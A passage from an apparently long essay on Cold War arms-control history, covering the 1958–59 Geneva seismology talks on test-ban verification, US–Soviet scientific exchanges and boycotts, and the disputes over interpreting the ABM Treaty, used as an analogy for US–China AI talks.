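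Some of the technical work went as advocates of such talks would hope. The Soviets used theory to estimate how far away a listening post could detect the sound of an explosion in the air. Three Western scientists spent a night analyzing more than 200 observations of real tests and found that the range was much shorter. After some argument, the Soviets accepted the Western figures. After several weeks, they also dropped their objections to using aircraft to collect radioactive debris. They had apparently feared spying, and under the compromise each country would fly its own aircraft over its own territory with foreign observers on board.

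Underground explosions were harder because the experts had data from only one, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier in September 1957. Seismographs could detect both explosions and earthquakes, and the experts hoped to tell them apart by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground should first rise at every distant station, whereas an earthquake makes it first fall at some of them. When the signal is weak, background noise can hide that first movement.

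The number of control posts depended on how small an explosion the system had to identify. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of 1-kiloton underground explosions would take about 650. William Penney, who led the British scientists, then proposed a compromise of about 170. That system would recognize about 90 percent of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, but only a small percentage of those as strong as a 1-kiloton explosion. Even at the 5-kiloton level, between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year would remain suspicious, and inspectors might have to visit the sites.

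Fisk suggested that the report describe all three systems, with the strengths and limits of each, which would have left the choice to governments. Fedorov insisted that it recommend one. According to Jacobson and Stein, Fisk tried hard to find out whether Washington considered the risk in Penney's system acceptable, but got no answer. The delegations recommended Penney's system anyway. They declared that a "workable and effective" control system was technically feasible, with the capabilities and limitations they had listed.

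Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, hoped that scientists who had put an international problem in scientific terms could "find a common language" despite their politics. Diplomats began negotiating a test ban on October 31, 1958.

### Technical Working Group 2

That same month the United States had finished a series of tests in Nevada, several of them underground. After studying the records, American seismologists lowered their estimate of Rainier's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. This made monitoring look harder, because weaker earthquakes are more common, so more of them resemble a weaker explosion. They also decided that a station could recognize the first movement of the ground only if the signal was three times as strong as the noise, instead of twice. In January 1959 the American negotiators announced that the number of suspicious earthquakes at the 5-kiloton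 level would be at least ten times the earlier estimate.

The Soviets refused for months to discuss the new data. In November they agreed to a meeting of experts, Technical Working Group 2, which had less than four weeks to find objective criteria for when inspectors could visit a suspicious site. The Americans wanted to start by recalculating what the 1958 system could detect. Fedorov treated the 1958 report as binding and dismissed the new results as "views". His government wanted a complete ban quickly, and the report was the technical foundation for one.

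The experts first quarreled over instruments. The Americans had recorded the Nevada tests with a standard Benioff seismograph. The Soviets objected that it did not match the instrument the experts had specified in 1958. In the second week, the two sides discovered that the English and Russian versions of the report allowed different readings of the specification. The Americans built a seismograph according to the Soviet reading and installed it in Oklahoma beside one like those used in Nevada. A small earthquake occurred within eight hours, and the instrument built to the Soviet reading was clearly worse at showing the first movement. This did not change the Soviet position, because the Soviets were arguing about which data the agreement allowed rather than which instrument worked better.

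The Americans also brought a new theory about cheating. Albert Latter and other physicists at the RAND Corporation had calculated that a large underground cavity could reduce an explosion's seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, so a 300-kiloton bomb might look like a 1-kiloton one. Latter opposed a test ban, but Hans Bethe, one of its best-known scientific supporters, presented the theory with him. Bethe later said he had felt "deeply embarrassed" because it implied that the Russians might cheat on a massive scale. One Soviet scientist said a cavity would make almost no difference, and another said it might even strengthen the signal. After private meetings, the Soviets accepted the theory as mathematically valid but said nobody had shown that it would work in practice.

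The dispute over which readings to include was more evenly balanced. To estimate an explosion's magnitude, seismologists average the readings from many stations. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko left out two Californian stations with unusually low readings and every station between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometers from the blast. For the largest of the Nevada explosions, the Soviet average was 5.1 and the American one 4.8. The American statistician John Tukey said that almost any other statistician would find the Soviet procedure very peculiar. But Riznichenko had a physical reason for it. Richards and Zavales explain that a layer deep in the Earth weakens seismic waves at roughly those distances, creating a "shadow zone". Including readings from that zone lowers the average, and the experts had too few well-recorded explosions to work out a reliable correction.

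### What a difference of 0.55 meant

Each side drew a line through its own version of the data to relate an explosion's yield to its magnitude. Barth gives the two formulas, in which *M* is the magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10:

- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

For a 1-kiloton explosion, log *Y* is zero, so the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet formula 4.2, a difference of 0.55. Each unit of magnitude means waves ten times as large, so the Soviets expected waves about three and a half times as large as the Americans did. The difference shrinks as the yield rises.

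| Yield | American magnitude | Soviet magnitude | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 | 0.55 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 | 0.32 |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 | 0.12 |

The two sides thus nearly agreed about large explosions and disagreed most about small ones, which would be easiest for a cheater to hide.

As a rule of thumb, earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so a drop of 0.55 multiplies their number by about three and a half. The 1958 conference had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a 1-kiloton explosion. The Americans later estimated 25,000, and the Soviets at first estimated 7,400. Dividing 25,000 by three and a half gives about 7,100, so the formulas account for nearly all of the gap between the American and Soviet estimates. In their final report the Soviets reduced their figure to 3,000,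 which the formulas alone do not explain.

If seismographs could rule out nine in ten of these events, 2,500 a year would still look suspicious on the American count, but only 300 would on the last Soviet count. The American figure made a ban on small underground tests look unenforceable, while the Soviet figure made it look fairly manageable.

Later measurements suggest the truth lay between the two. Richards and Zavales cite a 1981 formula for the Nevada site that gives a 1-kiloton explosion a magnitude of 3.92, almost exactly halfway between 3.65 and 4.2. They estimate that about 7,500 earthquakes a year have a magnitude of 4 or more. These figures imply roughly 9,000 earthquakes a year stronger than a 1-kiloton Nevada explosion, close to the 1958 estimate. The comparison is rough because seismologists have since changed how they measure magnitude. According to Richards and Zavales, the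 leading American seismologist, Carl Romney, was apparently using a formula in this period that gave a magnitude of 3.9 at 1 kiloton, rather than the formula Barth reports. If so, the American figure was less settled than it appeared in Geneva.

The experts also failed to agree on criteria for inspections. The Soviet proposal would have counted a suspicious event under a densely populated area as an earthquake. The Americans calculated that the Soviet criteria would also have classified two of the Nevada explosions as earthquakes. Fedorov complained that the American criteria would leave most events open to suspicion. The Americans agreed but said existing knowledge allowed nothing better. The group broke up in December with a joint list of technical improvements and three separate reports on everything else.

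### Why the scientists divided

Barth read the verbatim records and found that each scientist's position "correlated fully with his nationality". No Soviet scientist defended the Benioff seismograph, and no American attacked it. Ordinary politics does not explain the Americans' unity, because they held very different views on a test ban. Bethe and Latter, for example, disagreed about whether to have a treaty but agreed about the cavity.

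Barth found no proof of bad faith. The records contain no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, although they tried to save the 1958 report whatever the circumstances. The American scientists' instructions set broad topics and included no direction to stress disagreement. Official records are limited evidence of what the scientists believed, because a delegate who doubted his side's case was unlikely to admit it in front of the other side.

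In a 1962 book, the political scientist Robert Gilpin accused the Soviets of using "specious scientific arguments" against the American data and turning to "contrived technicalities" when those failed. The Soviet response to the Oklahoma experiment fits this description. But Gilpin also wrote in the book that the Russian scientists were "actually no more political" than the Americans. Jacobson and Stein, who quote this sentence, add that the Soviets seemed to have firm orders not to accept anything that made detection look harder, while the political limits on the Americans may have been self-imposed.

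The British scientists only partly fit the division by nation. Their report supported the Americans on most points but not on magnitude or the number of earthquakes, the figures that mattered most politically. Britain's government was keen on a test ban, so this exception might reflect either the scientists' independent judgment or their government's policy. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist in the American delegation, told Congress in April 1960 that the uncertainty about the number of small earthquakes was much larger than the change the new data had made. Many of his American colleagues came to agree with the Soviets that the number of inspections was essentially a political question.

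Most of the disputes were about facts, and later research resolved many of them. Values affected how each side handled what it didn't know. Fisk said that the Americans had to be "as careful and as conservative as we could" in analyzing the data, because they feared approving a system that would miss secret tests. The Soviets had more to fear from false alarms, which would bring foreign inspectors into their country. If Douglas is right about inductive risk, such different fears will produce different numbers. In 1958 the same rivals had agreed about sound waves, where they had 200 observations and much less room for judgment.

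Neither delegation's technical claims proved reliable. Romney testified in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, Richards and Zavales report, seismologists knew that the number was about zero. The Soviets had been right to be optimistic, but not for the reasons they gave in Geneva. The first movement of the ground proved to be a very unreliable way to tell earthquakes from explosions. Comparing two kinds of waves worked, because earthquakes produce much stronger surface waves than explosions of the same magnitude, but seismologists developed that method too late to help the negotiators.

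### The treaty of 1963

The technical talks did get negotiations started. The Soviet Union had already accepted a control system in principle in 1957, but the experts gave the two sides a specific one to negotiate over. Penney's network of about 170 posts remained the basis for bargaining for three years. The talks also changed some minds about Soviet intentions. Scoville wrote that many American delegates had arrived suspecting that the Soviets planned to test in secret, and that every Western representative he discussed it with had dropped the idea by the end. One reason was that the Soviets had pressed for a system sensitive enough to detect very small explosions. Scoville predicted that Moscow would openly abandon a moratorium rather than risk being caught cheating. In 1961 it resumed testing openly, after preparing for some time.

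However, the technical framing also let American officials put off deciding how much risk of undetected tests they would accept. Jacobson and Stein observe that supporters and opponents of a ban could both favor technical talks, because supporters hoped to solve the problems and opponents expected to expose them.

After the working group failed, diplomats tried to get around the dispute. In February 1960 the United States proposed banning only underground tests that produced a magnitude of 4.75 or more. The Soviets accepted this limit in March, on condition that both sides also temporarily stop smaller tests. The size of explosion that a magnitude limit allows depends on the local rock, even though the limit sounds neutral because the number is the same for everyone. Richards and Zavales calculate that this one would have allowed explosions of about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only about 2.5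 kilotons at what became the main Soviet site. If the governments had adopted it, the Soviets would eventually have discovered that they had accepted a much tighter restriction than the Americans.

Better science brought the sides closer together but did not produce a complete ban. By 1962, American scientists had lowered their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from about 100 a year to about 40. The United States reduced its request from 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union to between 8 and 10, but Khrushchev offered only 2 or 3. No further measurement could have resolved how many inspections to allow, and even if the two governments had agreed on a number, Kennedy might have failed to get a complete ban through the Senate.

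In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. This boundary roughly matches what experts had agreed on at the 1958 conference, which found explosions in the air and the oceans fairly easy to detect. Expert influence could explain the match, but so could public pressure to stop atmospheric tests, which were spreading radioactive fallout. The timing points to politics, because Khrushchev rejected Eisenhower's April 1959 offer to ban tests in the lower atmosphere and the ocean, then accepted a broader ban four years later, after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

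Underground tests continued at about one a week for three decades. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. Apart from a brief attempt in the late 1970s, governments still did not negotiate a complete ban until 1994.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

A later group of seismologists from rival states did much better. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts at Sweden's proposal, with members from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries. The group designed a system for exchanging seismic data and tested it three times. In 1984 countries exchanged measurements taken from seismograms, and in 1991 they exchanged the recorded waveforms as well. In the third test, which began in 1995, they ran a worldwide network continuously.

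Negotiators drew on this work for the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The system includes 170 seismic stations, as well as stations that detect radioactive material or sound waves in air and water. The treaty has never entered into force because several states that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so. The network operates anyway and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

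The group had far more evidence than the experts of 1959, partly because the failure of Technical Working Group 2 had helped persuade the American government to spend heavily on seismology. Military funding for the field rose more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s and paid for a network of about 125 standard stations around the world. By the 1990s seismologists had records of more than 1,500 underground tests, and some Americans had worked inside the Soviet Union since a private monitoring project in 1986.

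The group also had a narrower mandate, which covered how to collect and exchange data but not whether the resulting system would be adequate for verifying a ban. A Soviet seismologist could agree on a data format without increasing the number of foreign inspectors in his country. The group also had nearly two decades, whereas Technical Working Group 2 had to finish in weeks while diplomats waited for its answer. Neutral countries took a leading part, and Swedes chaired the group, whereas in 1959 two delegations had faced each other, joined only by a small British one.

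It is hard to say which of these differences mattered most, because they occurred together and the Cold War ended before the group's work was used in a treaty. The group did not bring about the ban by itself. It worked for 18 years before governments opened the negotiations that led to the treaty, but those governments then had a tested design to use.

The 1996 treaty kept the group's division of labor. A data center in Vienna analyzes the signals and sends the results to governments, which decide whether an event was a nuclear test. This resembles Jeffrey's proposal that scientists report the evidence and leave others to act on it. Technical Working Group 2 had looked for scientific criteria to determine when inspectors could visit a suspicious site. The treaty instead requires at least 30 of the 51 governments on its executive council to vote for an inspection.

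## Cold War scientific exchanges and what interrupted them

The seismologists in Geneva worked for governments that had agreed to talk, but other Soviet and American scientists kept meeting while their governments quarreled. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue for US–China talks on AI in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, and call US–Soviet cooperation "instructive" for such talks, though not completely analogous. If keeping politics out of exchanges protects them, those about pure science should have survived crises better than those with open political aims.

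### Pugwash and missile defense

In 1957 the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for twenty-two scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. They were answering a manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein that warned of nuclear war and called for an end to the arms race. Their aims were therefore openly moral, but they also claimed a kind of neutrality. *Pugwash in the 1960s cold war* (Kraft, 2024) describes their argument that natural scientists were especially able to suspend national allegiances. They preferred modest statements on narrow subjects to Eaton's appeals for world peace, which they thought would backfire.

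Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, makes the best-known case that these meetings changed Soviet policy, especially on defenses against ballistic missiles. American scientists had concluded that such defenses were dangerous. If one country could shoot down incoming missiles, its rival would build more to get through. In a crisis, each side would also be tempted to strike first, because its defenses would then face only the other's surviving missiles. According to the physicist Frank von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics* (1989), the Americans proposed a treaty to limit missile defenses during talks with Soviet scientists in 1964. The American and Soviet governments signed such a treaty eight years later.

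Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, checks Evangelista's argument step by step and finds good evidence that Soviet scientists changed their minds. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation seems to have been deeply skeptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year. Two Americans who met him before and after credited informal meetings in between. Later evidence of this influence comes from a letter that a group of Soviet scientists wrote to the Federation of American Scientists in 1983, after President Ronald Reagan proposed a new missile defense program. According to von Hippel (2013), in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*, they recalled that American physicists had persuaded senior Soviet colleagues in the 1960s, and asked whether the Americans had since changed their own minds. They remembered the argument, though they may also have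 been flattering people whose help they wanted.

The evidence that the scientists then persuaded Soviet leaders is much thinner. *The Power of Systems* (Rindzevičiūtė, 2016) reports that Premier Alexei Kosygin almost stormed out of a summit in June 1967 when the Americans pressed him to limit missile defenses. His government's position had changed by 1972, but Rani found very little evidence of scientists appealing directly to the leadership, which Soviet secrecy may explain. Evangelista worked in the Soviet archives and found less there than one might hope, according to interview notes in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (1994).

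Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. They wanted an arms-control success with the United States, they may have decided that missile defense would never work, and American officials were making the same argument as the scientists. Rani thinks it about as likely that the scientists' argument was crucial as that Soviet leaders would have accepted limits anyway. Those are modest odds for the most celebrated case of unofficial diplomacy, which people study largely because it seems to have succeeded. Not all of the treaty's supporters shared the scientists' reasoning. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that they used the treaty to pursue disarmament, stability and advantage over the rival, without agreeing on which was the purpose of arms control.

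The Americans already had their argument against missile defense when they came to Pugwash. The meetings gave Soviet scientists repeated chances to question them and judge whether they were sincere. The Soviet government never regarded the meetings as neutral. It hoped to use them for propaganda and tried, with mixed success, to control what its delegates said, but it kept sending them. In September 1968, weeks after Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, the conference met in Nice as planned.

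### The institute near Vienna

The founders of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis went much further than Pugwash in keeping politics out. President Lyndon Johnson's administration proposed an East–West research center in 1966, and scientific organizations from twelve countries signed its charter in 1972. The institute, based outside Vienna, worked on systems analysis, which uses mathematical models to help people make decisions about complex problems such as a country's energy supply. A RAND study for the founders described one of the disciplines that systems analysis grew out of as "relatively independent of social structures and national values."

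Rindzevičiūtė shows how much work the planners put into this neutrality. They considered energy and industrial management suitable subjects but thought public order, education and health services too ideological. They also excluded military research. McGeorge Bundy, who led the early negotiations for the United States, asked the economist Wassily Leontief not to raise the project in his capacity as a member of Pugwash. The institute's name was also meant to be obscure. Roger Levien, its second director, recalled that the term systems analysis had the virtue of ambiguity, because "no one was quite sure what it included or what it excluded."

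Both governments had political motives. Rindzevičiūtė suggests that the Americans saw these methods as suited to a market economy and hoped they would change the Soviet system from within. Soviet officials wanted access to Western computers that export controls denied them. The institute thus resembled one of Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements, except that its founders described it as apolitical.

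The arrangement produced real science. The economist Brian Arthur was trying to show that the best technology does not always win, because small early events can give a worse one a lead that keeps growing. Two Ukrainians who shared his office could help him with the mathematics when none of his American colleagues could. A team at the institute studying world energy needed Soviet figures that were secret, so colleagues from East Germany and Prague took the team's estimates to Moscow. If experts there called them unrealistic, the team revised them until it got a better response.

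Political assumptions still got into the models. A West German scholar told Rindzevičiūtė about a Russian mathematician who had designed a planning model for a single decision maker. The German objected that a democracy has many decision makers and that people are often irrational. The Russian replied that he did not model for fools. The two men could work in the same building, but they couldn't use mathematics to settle how many people should be in charge.

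At the end of 1981 the US National Academy of Sciences announced that it would stop paying the American membership fee to the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis. The fee was $2.3 million, out of the institute's annual budget of about $10 million. Reagan explained the government's decision in a March 1982 letter to Austria's chancellor, Bruno Kreisky (Reagan Library, *International Institute for Applied System Analysis*, 1986). He said money was short and other programs served American science better. He complained that the Soviets and Eastern Europeans got access to Western scientists and data without giving anything comparable in return. He also mentioned Soviet-sponsored oppression in Poland and a recent espionage case in which a Soviet employee had tried to obtain confidential data on North Sea gas.

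Reagan's main complaint was that the other side was gaining more, as people who explain cooperation by interests would expect. He didn't say that systems analysis was political. The neutral charter also gave him an argument for leaving, since he could ask whether every member was faithful to the institute's "open and scientific purpose."

Britain also left. Donella Meadows, an American scientist who worked at the institute, blamed Reagan's influence on Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, while Britain's Royal Society cited the American withdrawal and its funder's disappointment with the research. But the Soviet Union kept paying, and the institute survived. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences took over the American membership and raised private money for it for the next decade, according to the academy's *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis*.

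By 1986 relations had improved, and the State Department was willing to approve a $500,000 government grant if the funding agency took steps against Soviet abuses. The intelligence review behind that condition warned that the way the institute was organized made it impossible to deny Soviet staff access to advanced technology there. This openness worried the security agencies, but it also made the institute credible as a scientific body.

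### The scientists' boycotts

Scientists themselves caused some of the interruptions. The American and Soviet academies of science had exchanged visitors since 1959, and by the mid-1970s each was sending visitors for a total of 167 person-months a year, according to the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004). Then many American scientists decided that they could not separate these visits from how the Soviet state treated their colleagues.

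In 1978 Soviet courts gave long sentences to the physicist Yuri Orlov and the computer specialist Anatoly Shcharansky, who had monitored whether their country kept its international human rights promises. More than 2,400 American scientists, 13 of them Nobel laureates, announced they would severely restrict their cooperation with the Soviet Union (JTA's *2400 U.S. Scientists Warn USSR*).

The academy itself suspended some exchanges two years later, after the Soviet government exiled the physicist Andrei Sakharov to the city of Gorky. Sakharov had led work on the Soviet hydrogen bomb and had just condemned the invasion of Afghanistan when Soviet police stopped his car on January 22, 1980. Philip Handler, the president of the American academy, who had helped negotiate the apolitical institute near Vienna, called the exile "an act of deliberate bad will" (*US scientist says exile will hurt US-Soviet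 flow*, The Christian Science Monitor). In February his council suspended joint seminars, workshops and new projects for six months, and it later extended the suspension until 1985. The first meeting affected was an Arizona conference on how laser beams interact with matter, which had invited 20 American and 15 Soviet scientists (*US academy suspends exchanges with Soviet Union*).

The council made two exceptions. It let scientists follow their own consciences on individual visits, and it allowed new talks on international security and arms control. According to a Soviet academy document from December 1980, in the Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016), an American academy official saw such talks as one way to restore the meetings that had been broken off. The two academies began regular sessions on arms control in January 1982 and had held 30 by 2004.

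The academy stopped the meeting on lasers but went ahead with the talks on nuclear weapons, because its leaders considered the danger of nuclear war too important to stop talking about. The technical framing would lead one to expect the opposite, since laser physics is far less political than nuclear weapons.

Individual scientists also disagreed about whether to take part in exchanges. *The successes and challenges of US–Soviet scientific communication* (Doel, 2025) describes a group of American climate researchers who had accepted an invitation to a symposium in Siberia in 1980. Their leader, John Imbrie, polled colleagues on whether to go. One refused as "a matter of principles," while another wanted to keep personal contacts alive and avoid a new cold war. Four went. The microbiologist David Apirion spent a night in a Soviet jail that year after visiting people the government would not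 let emigrate. He never took part in an exchange again, and asked whether scientists should sacrifice their principles "to the Moloch of scientific progress."

People who wanted to continue the exchanges seldom relied on the neutrality of science. Physics Today (1980) listed their arguments that keeping the framework in place would make it easier to resume full exchanges later, that visitors could meet dissidents and learn how Soviet research worked, and that it was unfair to punish Soviet scientists who had no part in Sakharov's exile. Both they and their opponents were arguing about the moral and political effects of going to Moscow.

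It is hard to measure how much contact the boycotts prevented. Visits between the academies fell to 50 person-months a year in the early 1980s, but the National Research Council attributes the drop to budget cuts at the National Science Foundation, which paid for the visits. The drop is therefore weak evidence of how much Sakharov's exile or the war in Afghanistan reduced contact. Many American participants told Doel they remember the 1980s as a golden age of joint research, although people who stayed away would presumably remember the decade differently.

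Agreements between the U.S. and Soviet governments depended more directly on politics. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had promoted 11 agreements in science and technology in the early 1970s as a visible sign of better relations, which made them an obvious thing to cut when relations got worse. After Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981, Reagan announced that he would not renew the agreements on energy and on science and technology. The agreement on environmental research continued.

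The boycott also made it harder for the academy to help the people it was protesting about. By 1985 its contacts in Moscow had become so weak that it had no realistic hope of getting the Soviet academy to intervene in human-rights cases. The council decided to resume joint meetings while Sakharov was still in exile. Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, let him return to Moscow in December 1986. In 1988 the president of the Soviet academy publicly acknowledged that many scientists had suffered improper treatment. The National Research Council gives the American academy's stand some credit for this, but the Research Council is part of that academy, and by then Gorbachev was already letting thousands of people emigrate.

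### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

In July 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, arguing in part that nobody could verify a halt. That October the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, who advised Gorbachev, suggested to von Hippel that a private organization might monitor it.

At von Hippel's suggestion, three Western groups came to a workshop in Moscow the following May. The administration was unlikely to let the US Geological Survey take part, and an international association of legislators would proceed only if Washington joined the testing halt. That left the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. On May 28, 1986, it agreed with the Soviet academy to put three seismic stations around each country's main test site.

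The first station was running near the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk within two months. The speed mattered because many members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, objected to the one-sided openness. Velikhov later told von Hippel that when Gorbachev wondered whether to let the project go ahead, Velikhov replied that the Americans were already there.

Nobody presented this project as politically neutral. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) gives its purpose as demonstrating that "verification is not an obstacle" to a moratorium or ban. The measurements were still ordinary seismology, which either side could check. In September 1987, fourteen American scientists and their Soviet colleagues set off three large chemical explosions in the region to test the stations' sensitivity. The project had continued even though the Soviet moratorium it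 was meant to support had ended in February.

The publicity overstated how much the instruments did to establish that detection was possible. In 1979 a seismic array in Norway had already picked up a half-kiloton chemical explosion at the same Soviet site, about 4,000 kilometers away, during an earthquake in the Pacific. It was new, however, for the Soviet government to let in American scientists and their equipment. In 1958 the government had worried that inspectors would be spies.

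Von Hippel argues that after the project, verification no longer seemed to rule out a ban on underground tests. The House of Representatives called for both countries to stop testing for a year if the Soviets accepted inspections on their territory. The Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations resisted, but in 1992 Bush signed a spending bill that allowed at most 15 more tests before the end of September 1996. The Clinton administration decided that it needed none of them. Von Hippel helped organize the project and might overrate it. The Soviet Union also collapsed before the 1992 bill passed, which gave Congress a much simpler reason to stop testing.

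The project most clearly affected the US debate over a test ban. The Reagan administration also opposed a ban because it wanted to test warheads for two new missiles and an antimissile laser, and better monitoring could not resolve that objection. But as long as verification seemed impossible, officials could oppose a ban without defending the new weapons. Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), in *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests*, describe doubts about monitoring as a longstanding pretext for delay. Removing such a pretext does not settle a political dispute, but it makes it harder for officials to present the dispute as technical.

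### Why some contacts lasted

The contacts that lasted usually had more than one possible sponsor. Reagan could end an agreement between governments by not renewing it. He could also withdraw public money from the institute near Vienna, but other members kept it open and private donors paid for the Americans to take part. The environmental group was private, so it could make its own agreement with the Soviet academy even though the Reagan administration had refused to join the test halt. Soviet participants never had this independence. Every contact needed Moscow's permission, so private status on the American side helped only while Soviet leaders wanted the contact.

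Cooperation was also easier when the participants already knew one another. Velikhov had often visited Princeton, where von Hippel worked, and wore a Princeton tie when he welcomed von Hippel to Moscow in 1983. Doel argues that joint research did well in the 1980s because scientists had spent the previous two decades building trust and finding informal ways around official restrictions.

Apolitical language seems to have been most useful at the beginning. Without it, the two governments might never have agreed on a research program for the institute near Vienna. It helped less later, when critics asked why Americans should keep working with a government that had invaded Afghanistan and exiled Sakharov. Scientists who were trying to prevent nuclear war could point to that goal, but those who had come to discuss lasers could say only that their work was unrelated to those events, and many of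 their colleagues no longer accepted that. However, these are a few well-documented cases, and contacts that failed early left fewer records.

Scientists also tolerated more political trouble when exchanges gave them something they couldn't get elsewhere. During the Cold War, Americans needed exchanges to reach some Soviet data and places. Doel thinks global research networks have since reduced this need, which may be one reason American scientists cut ties with Russian colleagues more readily after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine than after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. American and Chinese AI researchers can already read each other's papers and download many of the same models. An exchange between them would probably have to offer something unpublished, such as test results or incident records, for people on either side to defend it in a crisis.

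## Arms-control treaties: defined terms, vague terms and verification

Unlike scientists at a Pugwash meeting, who could leave the meaning of their terms unsettled, governments that have signed a treaty must eventually decide whether a particular radar or laboratory violates it. Critics of the technical framing expect hidden disagreements to cause harm at that point. The histories of arms-control treaties can test this prediction, because some treaties use vague terms and others limit things that inspectors can count.

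### Missile defense and "other physical principles"

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to build nationwide defenses against long-range missiles. Article II defines an ABM system as one that counters such missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Under Article V, neither country could develop, test or deploy ABM systems at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Agreed Statement D, in FAS's *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), covers future inventions. If someone created ABM systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers, the two governments would discuss specific limits on them.

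The dispute began on October 6, 1985, when Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test defenses that used new physical concepts. Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative was working on such defenses, some for use in space. On this "broad" reading, Article V covered only the kinds of equipment that existed in 1972, and Statement D restricted only the deployment of anything newer. On the "narrow" reading, Article V banned testing any defense in space, whatever its technology.

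Lawyers disagreed about a comma in the ABM Treaty's definition of an ABM system. Harbour (1989), in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*, points out that the comma before "currently consisting of" makes the list that follows a description of ABM systems in 1972, not a limit on what counts as one. Senate staff who favored the broad reading had argued in *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987), a paper from the CIA's files, that Statement D would have been superfluous if the definition already covered future systems. Harbour's reading fits the grammar better, since Statement D itself refers to future inventions as "ABM systems".

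The disagreement was open in 1972. Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty and later advised Reagan on arms control, wrote a secret memorandum the day after McFarlane's broadcast. He called the legal question ambiguous and recalled that the Americans had wanted strict controls on futuristic systems, which the Soviets had resisted. In a second memorandum, *Broad Interpretation*, he explained that the negotiators couldn't define technologies they didn't yet understand, so they had compromised on Statement D. By 1985 the two governments had switched positions. The Americans wanted freedom to test, while the Soviet chief of staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, would accept only laboratory research, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Forces Chief Warns on 'Star Wars'*. The switch suggests that each side's reading of the treaty depended on what it wanted to build.

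Nitze also saw that the broad reading could hurt the United States. The treaty limited large radars by their "potential", the average power they emit in watts multiplied by the area of the antenna in square meters. The limit was three million, but radars for tracking objects in space were exempt. The Soviets were building a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia and said it was for tracking objects in space. Washington called it a violation, but Nitze noted that this charge depended on reading the exemption in light of the whole treaty. McFarlane, by contrast, had read Statement D on its own. The exact limit couldn't settle the dispute, because the exemption depended on the radar's purpose. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty.

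The reinterpretation did some damage. NATO allies and Congress objected, and within days Secretary of State George Shultz announced that the United States would keep to the narrow reading, though he called the broad one "fully justified." Congress then refused to pay for tests that went beyond the narrow reading. Nazarkin (2021), in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, calls missile defense the main reason Reagan and Gorbachev failed to reach agreements at their 1985 and 1986 summits. But Shultz denied that the treaty's meaning was the issue at the second summit, in Reykjavik. He said Gorbachev had asked to change the treaty so that it confined research to the laboratory for ten years, the Los Angeles Times reported in *The Reykjavik Summit*. Reagan would probably have refused that change however clear the original text had been.

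Experts tried to make the vague term precise. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that in 1987 Nitze and Gorbachev's adviser Velikhov discussed numerical limits for lasers and other new devices. A device that exceeded the limits would count as an ABM component. Their governments never adopted such limits. The Clinton administration returned to the narrow reading in 1993 and turned to another gap in the treaty, the line between defenses against long-range and shorter-range missiles. FAS's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (1994) states that both parties knew in 1972 that they were leaving this line undefined.

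In 1997 American and Russian negotiators agreed on part of the line between the missile defenses that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited and those it didn't. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, interceptors slower than 3 kilometers a second would be exempt if nobody tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometers a second with ranges above 3,500 kilometers. Each country would still decide for itself whether its faster interceptors complied. The United States never ratified these agreements. The treaty had lasted thirty years with its vague terms when the United States left it in June 2002, because President George W. Bush wanted a nationwide defense, which one of the treaty's clearest provisions prohibited.

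### Biological weapons and peaceful purposes

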